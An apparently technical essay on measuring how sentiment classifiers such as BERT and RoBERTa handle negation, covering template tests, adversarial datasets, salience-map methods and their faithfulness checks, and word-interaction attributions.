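Templates make it easy to produce large numbers of test cases. In *SYNTHEVAL*, Zhao, Köksal and colleagues (2024) filled the template "I thought this {NOUN} was {NEG ADJ}. But I was wrong." in 4,814 ways. A large RoBERTa classifier, trained on 15 sentiment datasets, misclassified 3,731 of them (77.5%). If the cases were independent, the 95% confidence interval would extend only 1.2 points either side of that error rate.

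They aren't independent. The only ways to get 4,814 sentences from two word lists of sensible length are 58 × 83 and 29 × 166. Suppose there were 83 adjectives and 58 nouns. If the classifier's answer depends mostly on the adjective, the 58 sentences that share an adjective will tend to succeed or fail together. A standard correction for such groups is

*n*(effective) = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

where *m* is the number of cases in each group and *ρ* is the correlation between results in the same group. With *ρ* = 0.5, the 4,814 sentences are worth 4,814/29.5, or about 163 independent ones. With *ρ* = 1, they are worth 83.

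Even that is generous, because all the sentences share one wording. Zhao and colleagues' other templates show how much the wording matters. The next table gives accuracy for DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT fine-tuned on SST-2, and for the large RoBERTa classifier. Zhao and colleagues count a negated bad adjective as positive.

| Template | DistilBERT, bad adjective | RoBERTa, bad adjective | DistilBERT, good adjective | RoBERTa, good adjective |
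|---|---|---|---|---|
| This book is not … | 99.8% | 100% | 100% | 99.4% |
| I don't think this book is … | 46.9% | 70.5% | 99.4% | 100% |
| I don't find anything … to say about this book | 38.3% | 100% | 95.0% | 99.8% |
| I can't find anything … to say about this book | 6.0% | 91.5% | 88.7% | 99.2% |
| I am unable to find anything … to say about this book | 5.9% | 86.6% | 99.9% | 98.9% |
| It isn't true that this book isn't … | 35.1% | 97.5% | 0.0% | 76.9% |

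A tester would conclude from the first template alone that DistilBERT handles negation almost perfectly, but from the fifth alone that it treats any negation as a sign of negative sentiment. Its mean accuracy with bad adjectives over the first five templates is 39%. If each template counts as one observation, the 95% interval runs from 0% to 87%, regardless of how many nouns are used to fill the slots.

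In the last row, DistilBERT labelled every sentence like "It isn't true that this book isn't nice" negative and about two thirds of the "isn't awful" versions positive. This suggests that it applied the "isn't" next to the adjective and ignored "It isn't true that".

Zhao and colleagues had the language model Llama 2 write and label 100,000 sentences, then compared its labels with each classifier's. They built their templates from errors that recurred among the 10,000 sentences with the largest disagreement. Because they were looking for failures, their results don't estimate how often these classifiers go wrong.

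Adding new wordings therefore helps more than lengthening the word lists. A user study by Ribeiro and colleagues also suggests this. They gave 18 people two hours to find faults in a BERT model that detects duplicate questions. Six worked unaided, six received a list of abilities to test, and six received both the list and the template tools.

| Group | Tests per person | Cases per test | Serious faults found |
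|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 5.8 | 7.3 | 2.2 |
| List of abilities | 10.2 | 5.0 | 5.5 |
| List and templates | 13.5 | 198 | 6.2 |

With templates, people produced 40 times as many cases per test but found on average less than one more serious fault each, a difference well within the spread of the results. Most of the benefit seems to have come from thinking of more things to test.

### Films, random seeds and real language

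An SST-2 classifier is trained on film reviews, so its mistakes on "The food is not poor" could come from the change of subject. In *How Emotionally Stable is ALBERT?*, Khurana, Nalisnick and Fokkens (2021) checked CheckList's findings by rewriting its tests to be about films. They fine-tuned ALBERT, a compact variant of BERT, on SST-2 ten times, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made during training.

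One run did unusually badly on SST-2, so they set it aside. The other nine had accuracies between 94.2% and 95.1% but varied widely on negated praise with neutral words in the middle, more than on any other test. This kind of negation is therefore hard for some classifiers even when the subject is films. Accuracy on SST-2 didn't predict which classifiers would struggle. Seeds 1 and 3 both scored 95.07%, but only seed 1 was among the three best at negation, so the gap between BERT and RoBERTa in CheckList could be partly due to chance.

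Templates about films can also have questionable labels. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska (2021) wrote their own negation templates about films for *The King is Naked*. Four kinds of small network, all about 90% accurate on SST-2, scored 40% to 48% on them, and BERT scored 79%. But one template produces sentences such as "This thriller movie is not extremely bad" and labels them positive. As with "not terrible", that label is debatable, so some of the recorded errors are defensible answers.

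Templates also leave out much of what makes real reviews difficult. Their word lists contain common adjectives such as "good" and "awful", whereas reviewers write phrases like "boilerplate clichés" and "connect-the-dots storyline". Template sentences are short, and lengthening them can produce odd phrases such as "given it's a Tuesday". Zhao and colleagues often saw classifiers misread irony but couldn't write a template for it, because irony depends too much on context. A low failure rate on templates therefore shows only that a classifier can handle easy cases. A high failure rate is more informative, provided the labels are correct, because a classifier that fails on easy sentences can't be relied on with hard ones.

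### Sentences written to fool a classifier

Another way to get difficult negations is to ask people to write sentences that trick the classifier. Potts and colleagues did this for DynaSent, a dataset of 121,634 sentences labelled positive, negative or neutral. In the first round, they searched Yelp reviews for sentences that a RoBERTa classifier was likely to have misread, such as those it called positive in one-star reviews. They used the results to train a better classifier. In the second round, crowdworkers tried to write sentences that the new classifier would get wrong but other people would get right. The workers saw its prediction after each attempt and could try again. Five other people then labelled every sentence.

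The workers succeeded about 19% of the time. Their sentences are more varied than templates, but many workers fell into the same habit of reporting what other people thought and then rejecting it. Dozens of sentences resemble "They said it would be great, but they were wrong", which is close to CheckList's "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't". Potts and colleagues found that workers wrote longer sentences with a wider vocabulary when they started from a real review sentence, so the second round's test set includes only sentences written that way.

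Potts and colleagues chose DynaSent's second-round test sentences so that the target classifier would do no better than chance. Its average F1 was 33.3, while people scored about 90. An earlier classifier, which the workers weren't trying to fool, scored 56.8 on the same sentences. The target's low score is partly a result of this selection, so it can't be compared fairly with other models' scores. DynaSent also covers all kinds of difficulty, so a tester interested in negation would first have to select the sentences with a negation cue and sort them by importance.

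### Newer models

*Test It Before You Trust It* (Racharak, Ragkhitwetsagul and colleagues, 2025) is the recent study most similar to the CheckList tests. The researchers edited 50 chat messages by hand and asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash for the sentiment before and after each edit. With negation added, GPT-4o's answers met the stated expectation in 88% to 90% of cases, depending on the prompt, and Gemini's in 78% to 88%. With only 50 messages, a score of 88% has a 95% interval from 76% to 94%. Swapping in a synonym caused about as many failures, with pass rates of 84% to 88% for GPT-4o and 82% to 84% for Gemini, so the errors may have little to do with negation.

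Two studies test negation in other tasks. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026), eight models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, often repeated their original answer after the prompt was negated, changing a correct answer in only 28.9% to 62.6% of cases. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) reports that models were much less accurate on negated prompts than on plain ones, although their internal scores did change with the negation. Neither study gives a failure rate for sentiment classification, where a model only has to choose a label.

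Rerunning CheckList's tests on a current model would take little work, since the repository includes the sentences and the scoring code. But the tests have been public since 2020, so a newer model may have been trained on them. Writing new wordings and word lists for the same patterns would reduce that risk.

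## Reading salience maps of negated sentences

Template and edit tests compare predictions across many sentences, whereas a salience map scores each word in one sentence for its influence on a single prediction. LIT can show four kinds of salience map for any sentence in a dataset. A "not" in a strong colour falls well short of proving that the classifier handled the negation, because of how the scores are calculated.

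### Five ways to score a word

BERT receives each piece of text as an embedding, a vector of numbers. If *x*ᵢ is the embedding of piece *i* and *f* is the log-odds of "positive", the gradient ∇ᵢ*f* is the vector of rates at which *f* changes as each number in *x*ᵢ changes.

The gradient norm is the length of that vector:

*s*ᵢ = ‖∇ᵢ*f*‖ = √(sum of the squared components of ∇ᵢ*f*)

A high score means that a tiny change to the embedding would move the prediction a lot. The score is never negative, so it can't separate words that support a label from words that oppose it (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, 2021).

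Gradient times input keeps the sign by multiplying the gradient and the embedding component by component and adding the results:

*s*ᵢ = ∇ᵢ*f* · *x*ᵢ

This estimates how much *f* would fall if the embedding shrank to zero, and the estimate is exact only if *f* is linear.

Integrated gradients (IG) uses many gradients instead of one. The tester picks a baseline *b*, an input meant to carry no information, such as a row of zeros, padding tokens or mask tokens. The method moves from the baseline to the real sentence in *m* equal steps and averages the gradients along the way:

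*s*ᵢ = (*x*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ) · (1/*m*) Σₖ ∇ᵢ*f*(*b* + (*k*/*m*)(*x* − *b*)), for *k* = 1 to *m*

With enough steps, the scores add up to *f*(*x*) − *f*(*b*), a property called completeness.

LIME needs no gradients. It makes hundreds or thousands of copies of the sentence with random words masked or removed, gets the classifier's prediction for each copy, and fits a linear model to the results:

prediction ≈ *w*₀ + Σᵢ *w*ᵢ*z*ᵢ

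Here *z*ᵢ is 1 if the copy contains word *i* and 0 if it doesn't, and *w*ᵢ is the word's score. Copies closer to the original get more weight.

Word deletion, which *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (2022) lists as occlusion, is the simplest:

*s*ᵢ = *f*(sentence) − *f*(sentence without word *i*)

| Map | Has a sign | Baseline or replacement | Unit it scores |
|---|---|---|---|
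| Gradient norm | No | None | Word piece |
| Gradient times input | Yes | Zero, by implication | Word piece |
| Integrated gradients | Yes | Zeros, padding or mask tokens | Word piece |
| LIME | Yes | Mask token, "unknown" token or removal | Word |
| Word deletion | Yes | Removal or a mask token | Word |

### Classes, probabilities and word pieces

Each map explains a single number, so the reader needs to know which class that number refers to before interpreting a signed score. If it is the log-odds of "positive", a score above zero means that the word pushed the prediction towards "positive". Using the log-odds of "negative" instead reverses every sign but leaves the gradient norm unchanged.

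A tutorial on LIT's website shows how easily this causes confusion. In Learning Interpretability Tool's *Salience Maps for Text*, a small SST-2 classifier labels "a sometimes tedious film" and three edited versions. The tutorial treats the changing LIME scores as signs that "sometimes" and "often" weaken or strengthen the next word. But in an earlier example, it reads a positive score as support for the predicted label, whichever label that is. If the same holds here, the scores mean something else:

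| Sentence | Predicted label | LIME score of the first modifier | Direction of its push |
|---|---|---|---|
| sometimes tedious | Negative | Positive | Towards negative |
| often tedious | Negative | Negative | Towards positive |
| sometimes exciting | Positive | Negative | Towards negative |
| often exciting | Positive | Positive | Towards positive |

"Sometimes" pushes towards "negative" and "often" towards "positive" with both adjectives. An additive classifier would produce the same signs. The sizes of the scores might still reveal an interaction, but the sign changes don't. Testers comparing maps of several sentences should use the same class for all of them.

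It also matters whether the map explains log-odds or a probability. If *p* is the probability of "positive", its gradient is

∇ᵢ*p* = *p*(1 − *p*) ∇ᵢ*f*

The factor *p*(1 − *p*) is the same for every word, so switching to probabilities leaves the ranking unchanged for the gradient norm and for gradient times input. But the switch can make all the scores tiny. The factor is about 0.002 for the SST-2 fragment about parental units, where *p* was 0.0021. IG averages gradients from many points, each with its own factor, so its ranking can change.

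BERT also splits some words into pieces, so getting one score per word requires combining the pieces' scores. Wagner and Foster (2023), in *Investigating the Saliency of Sentiment Expressions in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, use the highest score. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, tried both the highest score and the sum, and found small differences that varied by method. For IG, the sum has the advantage of preserving completeness.

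This matters for negation because BERT's tokenizer splits at apostrophes, so "n't" becomes "n", an apostrophe and "t". A map can therefore divide the influence of one cue among three faintly highlighted pieces. LIT's implementation of LIME also splits at punctuation, and a copy of the sentence missing only the "t" doesn't cleanly test the negation.

### One map, two kinds of classifier

The additive classifier from the case study gives "not" a weight of −3 and "ultimate" a weight of +2, so the log-odds for "It's not the ultimate depression-era gangster movie" are −1. Deleting "not" raises the log-odds to +2, so its deletion score is −1 − 2 = −3. Deleting "ultimate" lowers them to −3, so its deletion score is −1 − (−3) = +2. The other words have deletion scores of 0.

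A hypothetical classifier that does reverse polarity gives "ultimate" +2, changes that to −2 when "not" is present, and gives "not" no weight of its own. The sentence's log-odds are therefore −2. Deleting "not" raises them to +2, so "not" gets a salience score of −2 − 2 = −4. Deleting "ultimate" leaves "not" with nothing to reverse, so the log-odds rise to 0 and "ultimate" gets a salience score of −2 − 0 = −2.

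Both maps highlight only "not" and "ultimate", with "not" highlighted more strongly. A map that shows only the size of the scores would hardly let a reader tell these classifiers apart.

"Ultimate" scores +2 in one map and −2 in the other. This difference in sign is a useful hint, but an additive classifier can also produce the second map. With a constant of +4, a weight of −4 for "not" and a weight of −2 for "ultimate", it scores −2 on the full sentence, +2 without "not" and 0 without "ultimate", just as the classifier that reverses does. It would be an odd sentiment classifier, because it counts "ultimate" as criticism, but a tester can't rule it out from the deletion map. A tester can build an additive classifier to match any signed map by using the map's scores as weights.

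The other methods give different results from one another for the reversing classifier. To see why, let *n* be 1 if "not" is present and 0 if absent, define *u* the same way for "ultimate", and treat *n* and *u* as the embeddings. The additive classifier is *f* = −3*n* + 2*u*, and the reversing one is *f* = 2*u*(1 − 2*n*).

| Map | Additive: "not" | Additive: "ultimate" | Reversing: "not" | Reversing: "ultimate" |
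|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 3 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Gradient times input | −3 | +2 | −4 | −2 |
| IG from a baseline of zeros | −3 | +2 | −2 | 0 |
| LIME, all four copies weighted equally | −3 | +2 | −2 | 0 |
| Word deletion | −3 | +2 | −4 | −2 |

IG gives "ultimate" a score of zero, although the classifier reverses that word's sentiment. Along the path from the baseline, *n* and *u* rise together from 0 to 1. The gradient for "ultimate" at point *t* is 2(1 − 2*t*), which is positive in the first half and negative in the second, so it averages to zero. LIME similarly averages over copies of the sentence with and without "not". A reader who expects the salience map to highlight both words whenever a classifier handles negation would wrongly reject this classifier.

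This result depends on the baseline. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) describes a variant called sequential IG, which masks one word at a time and holds the others fixed. By completeness, each word's total attribution is then the log-odds with the word minus the log-odds with a mask in its place. In the example, the totals are −4 and −2, the same as with deletion.

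### What a salient "not" shows

If the map is faithful, a high score for "not" is evidence that the word affected this prediction. The score doesn't show whether "not" changed the effect of "ultimate", acted as a general sign of criticism, or formed part of a memorised phrase.

*The Effect of Negation on CLIP in Medical Imaging* (2025) examines a model that matches chest X-rays with text. The relative score of the negation token was 0.107 in the original model and rose to 0.112 and 0.127 after two kinds of extra training. The paper concludes that the training helps the model understand clinical negation. But the score could also rise if the model had only learned to react more strongly to the negation word, whatever came after it.

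A map that looks right can also have several explanations. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) shows maps for reviews in which the paper's method selects "never boring" and "very little positive", the phrases a person would choose. But all three explanations of the gangster example fit such a map, including that the classifier stored the phrase.

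A negation can influence a model's answer without making it correct. *How Language Models Process Negation* tested six open-weight language models on 648 pairs of prompts, such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" and the same prompt without "not". Adding the negation moved the balance between the two candidate answers in the right direction in 95% to 98% of pairs, but the shift was often too small, and the models preferred the right answer for only 45% to 58% of the negated prompts.

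Affixes raise the same problem. *Revisiting subword tokenization* (2024) applied IG to language models judging the sentiment of single words. It found high scores on negative affixes and describes this as the affix reversing the sentiment. The models also labelled too many of these words negative. An affix with a fixed negative effect would explain both findings without any reversal.

### When "not" has a low score

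A pale "not" can be the correct result. In "It's a dull, ugly film that I will not remember", the negation matters little to the sentiment, so removing "not" should barely change even a perfect classifier's output. The same is true of "not" before a neutral word, as in "The director is not French".

Redundancy can hide a cue that matters. In "It was never, not for a minute, funny", deleting either "never" or "not" leaves the sentence negative, so both cues can have deletion scores near zero, even though deleting both would reverse the meaning.

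Something similar happens inside the network. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) call it attention self-repair in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*. Attention is the step in which a model like BERT takes a weighted average of information from different positions in the text. Suppose three positions have weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 and carry the values 1, 1 and 0. The output is 1. If one of the first two positions drops out, the other takes over its weight, because the weights must add up to 1. The output therefore stays at 1 unless both positions drop out.

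Edin and colleagues prove that the gradient for each position's attention score is then close to zero, even though the two positions together determine the output. They found this effect in every language model they tested. To correct for it, they changed the gradient calculation to approximate removing several positions at once. This gave more faithful maps than earlier gradient methods on several models and tasks, including sentiment classification. They tested language models that generate text, but BERT's attention uses the same kind of weights, so the problem probably affects it too.

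The gradient for an important word can also vanish because the prediction has levelled off. The Learning Interpretability Tool tutorial warns that there is no simple way to tell such a word from an irrelevant one. Integrated gradients (IG) is meant to fix this, but its averaging can cancel out a word's effects, as it did for "ultimate".

Maps of the network's later layers are also hard to interpret because a word's position may hold information gathered from other words. Eshuijs and colleagues caution about this when they propose a map that traces the output of influential attention heads, the separate units that carry out attention, back to positions in the text. *How Language Models Process Negation* reports that in two of its models, attention copies the representation of "not" to the position of the negated word. A map of this type could therefore assign the influence of "not" to "ultimate".

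### Planting a known answer

All of this assumes that the scores reflect what the classifier computed. This is hard to check, because nobody knows in advance which words a trained network relied on. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) got around the problem by altering the training data so that the classifier would learn to rely on words they had chosen.

They added made-up tokens to copies of SST-2 sentences and set the labels by a simple rule, which made the dataset 20% larger. There were three rules:

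- Single token: one token means "negative" and another means "positive".
- Token in context: those tokens count only if a third special token is also present.
- Ordered pair: two tokens appear together, and the one that comes first decides the label.

BERT classifiers trained on the mixed data correctly labelled at least 99.7% of new sentences containing planted tokens. A classifier trained on the original data scored 50%, so the classifiers trained on mixed data must have relied on the planted tokens. Bastings and colleagues then measured precision, the share of a map's top one or two tokens that were planted. In a sentence of about 20 tokens, choosing at random would give a precision of roughly 0.05 with one planted token and 0.1 with two.

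| Map for BERT on SST-2 | Single token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Mean of the gradient's components | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| IG, baseline of zeros | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| IG, mask tokens as baseline | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| IG, padding as baseline | 0.79 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| LIME, 100 copies | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
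| LIME, 3,000 copies | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 |

The gradient norm, one of the simplest methods, found nearly every planted token. Averaging the gradient's components instead of taking their norm cut precision by more than half, because positive and negative components cancel. Integrated gradients (IG) depended heavily on the baseline. With mask tokens as the baseline, explaining probabilities instead of log-odds lowered its single-token precision from 0.71 to 0.48, while using more steps made little difference. LIME improved with more copies of the input, and for the token-in-context rule it did much better when it replaced tokens with an "unknown" token (0.88) than with a mask token (0.62).

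These results don't carry over to other networks. For an LSTM, an older design that reads a sentence in order, gradient times input scored 1.00, 0.76 and 0.92, while the gradient norm scored only 0.95, 0.50 and 0.51. Each figure also comes from a single trained model.

Even a salience map that highlights the right tokens doesn't show the rule that connects them. Under the ordered-pair rule, the label depends entirely on which of two tokens comes first, but the gradient norm highlights both tokens in either order. Negation is an interaction between inputs, and Bastings and colleagues say that salience doesn't reveal such interactions.

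Planted tokens are probably also easier to find than "not", because the rule alone decides the label of every planted sentence. Eshuijs and colleagues planted a subtler cue, adding actors' names to film reviews for GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, so that one name went with praise and another with criticism. With the names in only 0.3% of training reviews, accuracy on favourable reviews fell from 84% to 54% when the "bad" actor's name replaced the original. LIME and their own method separated the planted name from random names better than IG did, and their method needed one run of the model, while LIME needed 3,000.

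### Comparisons that disagree

Other studies leave the data alone and hide the words that a map ranks highest. If the map is faithful, the classifier should do worse than when random words are hidden. *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (Atanasova et al., 2020) combined a test of this kind with four others, on three tasks and three types of network. Gradient methods came first or second in all nine combinations of task and network, and methods that hide words one at a time did worst overall.

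The settings mattered as much as the method. For BERT on the sentiment of tweets, gradient times input had an average score of 0.75 when Atanasova and colleagues took the length of the component-by-component product, which discards the sign, and 0.31 when they took its mean. Random saliency scores got 0.19. One of the five tests measures agreement with words that people marked as important, so it tests plausibility rather than faithfulness, but gradient methods also led on the faithfulness test alone.

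Wagner and Foster found the opposite order. They trained BERT to classify opinions about particular features of restaurants and laptops, then retrained it on text with some words masked so that masked text would resemble its training data.

| Words the classifier could see | LIME | Gradient times input (length) | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the top-ranked quarter | 82.6% | 79.3% | 72.2% |
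| Everything except the top-ranked quarter | 69.3% | 75.1% | 80.8% |

Accuracy was 84.6% with the whole review visible and 69.3% with every word masked. Masking only the quarter of words that LIME ranked highest lowered accuracy just as much. The gradient map missed some of the useful words.

Unfamiliar input may explain part of the conflict. Ordinary fine-tuning rarely includes sentences with half their words masked, so a classifier's output on them may reflect the strange format more than the missing words. For *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023) fine-tuned RoBERTa with random masking in half of each training batch. On 16 datasets, maps made by hiding words were then generally more faithful than gradient maps. This suggests that such methods scored poorly in earlier comparisons partly because the classifiers hadn't been trained on masked input.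 Deleting "not" from a review has the advantage of usually leaving an ordinary sentence, whereas deleting "ultimate" may not.

Another check is whether a classifier's map changes with what it has learned. Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021), in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, trained two BERT classifiers on SST-2 that differed only in the random starting values of their final layers. They also made a version with random final layers and no further training. For each pair of classifiers, they took the top quarter of tokens in each map and divided the number of tokens found in both sets by the number found in at least one. If each set has five tokens and four are shared, the overlap is 4/6, or 67%.

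| Map | Overlap, two trained classifiers | Overlap, trained and randomised | Tokens hidden before the label changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 63% | 69% | 50% |
| IG | 53% | 49% | 38% |
| SHAP | 63% | 23% | 22% |
| Random scores | Not reported | Not reported | 61% |

SHAP resembles LIME but weights the altered copies so that each score estimates a word's average effect over all combinations of the other words. Of the three methods, only SHAP produced a map that changed much when the final layers were randomised. The words highlighted by the gradient norm for the original classifier overlapped slightly more with those for the randomised classifier than with those for a second trained one, so many of its highlights can't depend on what the final layers had learned about sentiment. The check is incomplete because the rest of BERT kept its trained weights and could still distinguish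 important words from unimportant ones.

The last column gives the share of tokens that Zafar and colleagues had to hide, in order of score, to change the trained classifier's label. By this measure SHAP was best and the gradient norm worst, although the gradient norm was nearly perfect at finding planted tokens. The planted-token test measures whether the deciding token is at the top of the map, while the last column measures how quickly the label changes as tokens are hidden.

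*XAI-Units* (2025), which provides artificial models with known behaviour for testing attribution methods, reports no consensus on how to evaluate these methods. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that the common measures of faithfulness aren't equivalent, and that methods with completeness automatically pass any test of whether the scores add up to the change in prediction. IG therefore passes that test with the reversing classifier, where it gives "ultimate" a score of zero.

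The same word can rank highest under one salience method and lowest under another. Bastings and colleagues show four maps of one SST-2 sentence containing "eastwood". The gradient norm ranks that word highest, gradient times input and LIME rank it lowest, and integrated gradients puts it in the middle.

### A procedure for negation

Bastings and colleagues tried at least 25 configurations of four salience methods on BERT. Someone who looks through that many maps will probably find one that highlights "not". The order of work below guards against this.

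1. Choose the method, the class, the baseline and the rule for combining word pieces before looking at any map. For a BERT classifier, the gradient norm is a reasonable first choice for finding influential words, with word deletion to supply the signs.
2. Check that the method can detect a known effect. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) makes a similar check a condition for any claim about faithfulness: the measurement must detect a sentiment word that the tester has deliberately inserted. Adding "awful" to a bland sentence is enough for a first trial.
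3. Run a second method of a different type, and report the sentences on which the two disagree. Repeat the first map on a classifier with randomised final layers. If "not" is equally prominent there, its colour says little about what the classifier learned from SST-2.
4. Compare numbers, not colours. In three user studies, *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (2022) found that the length of a word affected how important readers thought it was, and "not" is much shorter than "ultimate".
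5. Turn the map's suggestion into an edit whose result could prove it wrong.

In the gangster sentence, "not" appears to reverse "ultimate". The four-sentence test checks this directly by using "ultimate" and "worst", each with and without "not". It needs fewer predictions than LIME uses for a single map, so a tester can run it on every sentence where "not" stands out and on a sample of those where it doesn't.

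## Attributing a prediction to word pairs and word order

Single-word salience maps divide a prediction among separate words, so they can't show an effect that two words produce only together. Other methods score combinations of words, such as "not" with "ultimate", or score a word's position separately from its presence. A tester who uses four edited sentences to test an interaction has to choose the words first, but these methods can search a whole sentence for the words that "not" affects.

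### Shapley values for two words

Several of these methods build on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. For text, the players are words and the winnings are the log-odds. The words enter the sentence one at a time, in every possible order, and each word's value is the average change in the score when it enters. With *n* words, and *v*(*S*) for the score when only the words in *S* are visible, the value of word *i* is

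φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ]

where the sum covers every set *S* that leaves out *i*.

The invented classifier that reverses polarity gives "ultimate" a score of +2, "not" 0, the two together −2, and an empty sentence 0. If "not" is added first, the score stays at 0 and "ultimate" then lowers it by 2. If "ultimate" is added first, it raises the score by 2 and "not" then lowers it by 4. Averaged over both orders, "not" contributes −2 and "ultimate" contributes 0. Integrated gradients and LIME gave the same scores, which don't show that "not" reverses the polarity of "ultimate".

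The interaction of the pair makes it visible:

*I* = *v*(both) − *v*(not) − *v*(ultimate) + *v*(neither) = −2 − 0 − 2 + 0 = −4

The Shapley value gives half of this −4 to each word, so the +2 for "ultimate" becomes 0. For the additive classifier with weights of −3 and +2, the interaction is −1 + 3 − 2 + 0 = 0. The calculation compares "ultimate" with a gap or a mask instead of a second adjective, so its result depends on how the classifier treats gaps.

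### Contextual decomposition

Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018), in *Beyond Word Importance*, were the first to extract negation from a network as a score of its own. Their method, contextual decomposition, works on an LSTM, which updates a vector *h* after each word. The user picks a phrase, and the method splits the vector after word *t* into two parts:

*h*ₜ = βₜ + γₜ

The first part, β, comes from the phrase alone, and the second, γ, comes from everything that involves other words. The phrase's score is the value of β after the last word, multiplied by the weights of the network's final layer.

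The split is difficult because the LSTM passes sums through curved functions such as tanh and then multiplies the results. Murdoch and colleagues divide each curved function among its inputs by averaging over the orders in which the inputs could enter, as the Shapley value does. With two inputs, the share of *y*₁ is

*L*(*y*₁) = ½ [tanh(*y*₁) − tanh(0)] + ½ [tanh(*y*₁ + *y*₂) − tanh(*y*₂)]

Each factor the network multiplies is then a sum, so multiplying out the sums gives separate products. Products that involve only the phrase go into β, and products that mix the phrase with other words go into γ.

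To score a negation, they subtract the scores of the parts from the score of the whole:

negation interaction = score("isn't a bad film") − score("isn't") − score("a bad film")

This takes three phrase scores, each of which needs about one pass through the network.

They searched the SST training data for phrases of fewer than ten words that began with one of eleven negation cues, such as "not", "lacks" or "never", followed by a phrase labeled positive or negative. Their LSTM was 87.2% accurate on two-class SST. Its interaction scores for negated criticism and negated praise were clearly separate, and both were near the extremes for short phrases in general. When the scores were calculated by deleting words, the two groups overlapped around zero, so deletion missed many negations. An additive classifier would have had an interaction score of zero for every negation.

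Murdoch and colleagues show this result as a plot, without an error rate. They also took the phrases from the training data, so the LSTM could have memorised some of them. However, when they averaged the β vectors for each pair of words, the nearest neighbours of "not bad" included "never dull", "n't drag" and "never fails". The network therefore represented different negated criticisms in a similar way, which suggests that it had learned something more general than individual phrases.

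The interaction is accurate only if the phrase scores used to calculate it are accurate. One test of these scores used reviews containing a long phrase whose sentiment was opposite to the review's. It compared the scores of positive and negative phrases using a statistic that is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. Contextual decomposition reached 0.74, word deletion 0.58 and integrated gradients 0.33.

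The main drawback is that someone has to work out the split again for each type of network. In 2020 there was no version for models like BERT, but *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 paper that applies contextual decomposition to them.

### Integrated Hessians

Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, avoid this problem by using only derivatives, which are available for almost any network. Integrated gradients gives each word a score, and that score itself depends on the other words. Applying integrated gradients a second time, to the score of word *i*, shows how much of it is due to word *j*. With *x* for the input and *b* for the baseline, the result for two different inputs is

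Γᵢⱼ = (*x*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ)(*x*ⱼ − *b*ⱼ) × ∫₀¹∫₀¹ *st* · ∂²*f*(*b* + *st*(*x* − *b*)) / ∂*x*ᵢ∂*x*ⱼ d*s* d*t*

The second derivative measures how the effect of one input changes as the other changes. A Hessian is a table of such derivatives, hence the name integrated Hessians. For real text, the method sums the results over all the numbers in each word's embedding. The scores for all pairs, plus a main effect for each word, add up to *f*(*x*) − *f*(*b*).

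For the reversing classifier, *f* = 2*u* − 4*nu*, where *n* stands for "not" and *u* for "ultimate". The second derivative is −4 everywhere, and the double integral of *st* is ¼, so the pair's score is −1. This score counts twice, once for each order of the pair. The main effects are −1 for "not" and +1 for "ultimate", and the four numbers add up to −2, the log-odds of the sentence. Half of the interaction of −4 goes into the main effects, so "not" gets a negative main effect although it has no effect alone. A nonzero pair score is therefore a better guide to negation than the main effects. The additive classifier's pair score is zero.

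*Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes integrated Hessians as the continuous counterpart of the Shapley-Taylor index, which is computed by removing words instead of taking derivatives. In this example, the index assigns the whole −4 to the pair.

Janizek and colleagues compared two SST classifiers on the sentence "this movie was not bad". DistilBERT classified it as positive with 98.2% confidence, and a small convolutional network classified it as negative with 97.6% confidence. DistilBERT had a positive interaction between "not" and "bad", while the convolutional network had mostly negative interactions, such as those between "movie" and "not" and between "movie" and "bad". This result is consistent with DistilBERT's higher overall accuracy (91% versus 82%), but the comparison covers only one sentence, and "not bad" is a very common phrase.

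A positive interaction between "not" and "bad" doesn't prove that a classifier handles negation, because a score that levels off can also produce one, as it did in the additive classifier with a floor. Janizek and colleagues found this effect in "a bad, terrible, awful, horrible movie", where the four adjectives interact positively. Levelling off can't explain DistilBERT's result for "not bad", since that prediction was strongly positive, but a tester should check the prediction before interpreting the sign of an interaction.

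Other pairs are hard to interpret at all. In one SST sentence, "a" and "good" interact negatively. Janizek and colleagues suggest that the prediction may have levelled off, that the model may have learned an odd pattern, or that the effect may involve more than two words. Negation often does involve more. *How does this interaction affect me?* (2020) gives the example of "not very bad", where the joint effect of "very" and "bad" depends on "not". Its method scores the two words alone, with everything else replaced by a baseline:

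score = *f*(only "very bad" visible) − *f*(baseline)

This removes the influence of "not" from the score for "very bad", so the tester has to score all three words together to see the effect of the negation.

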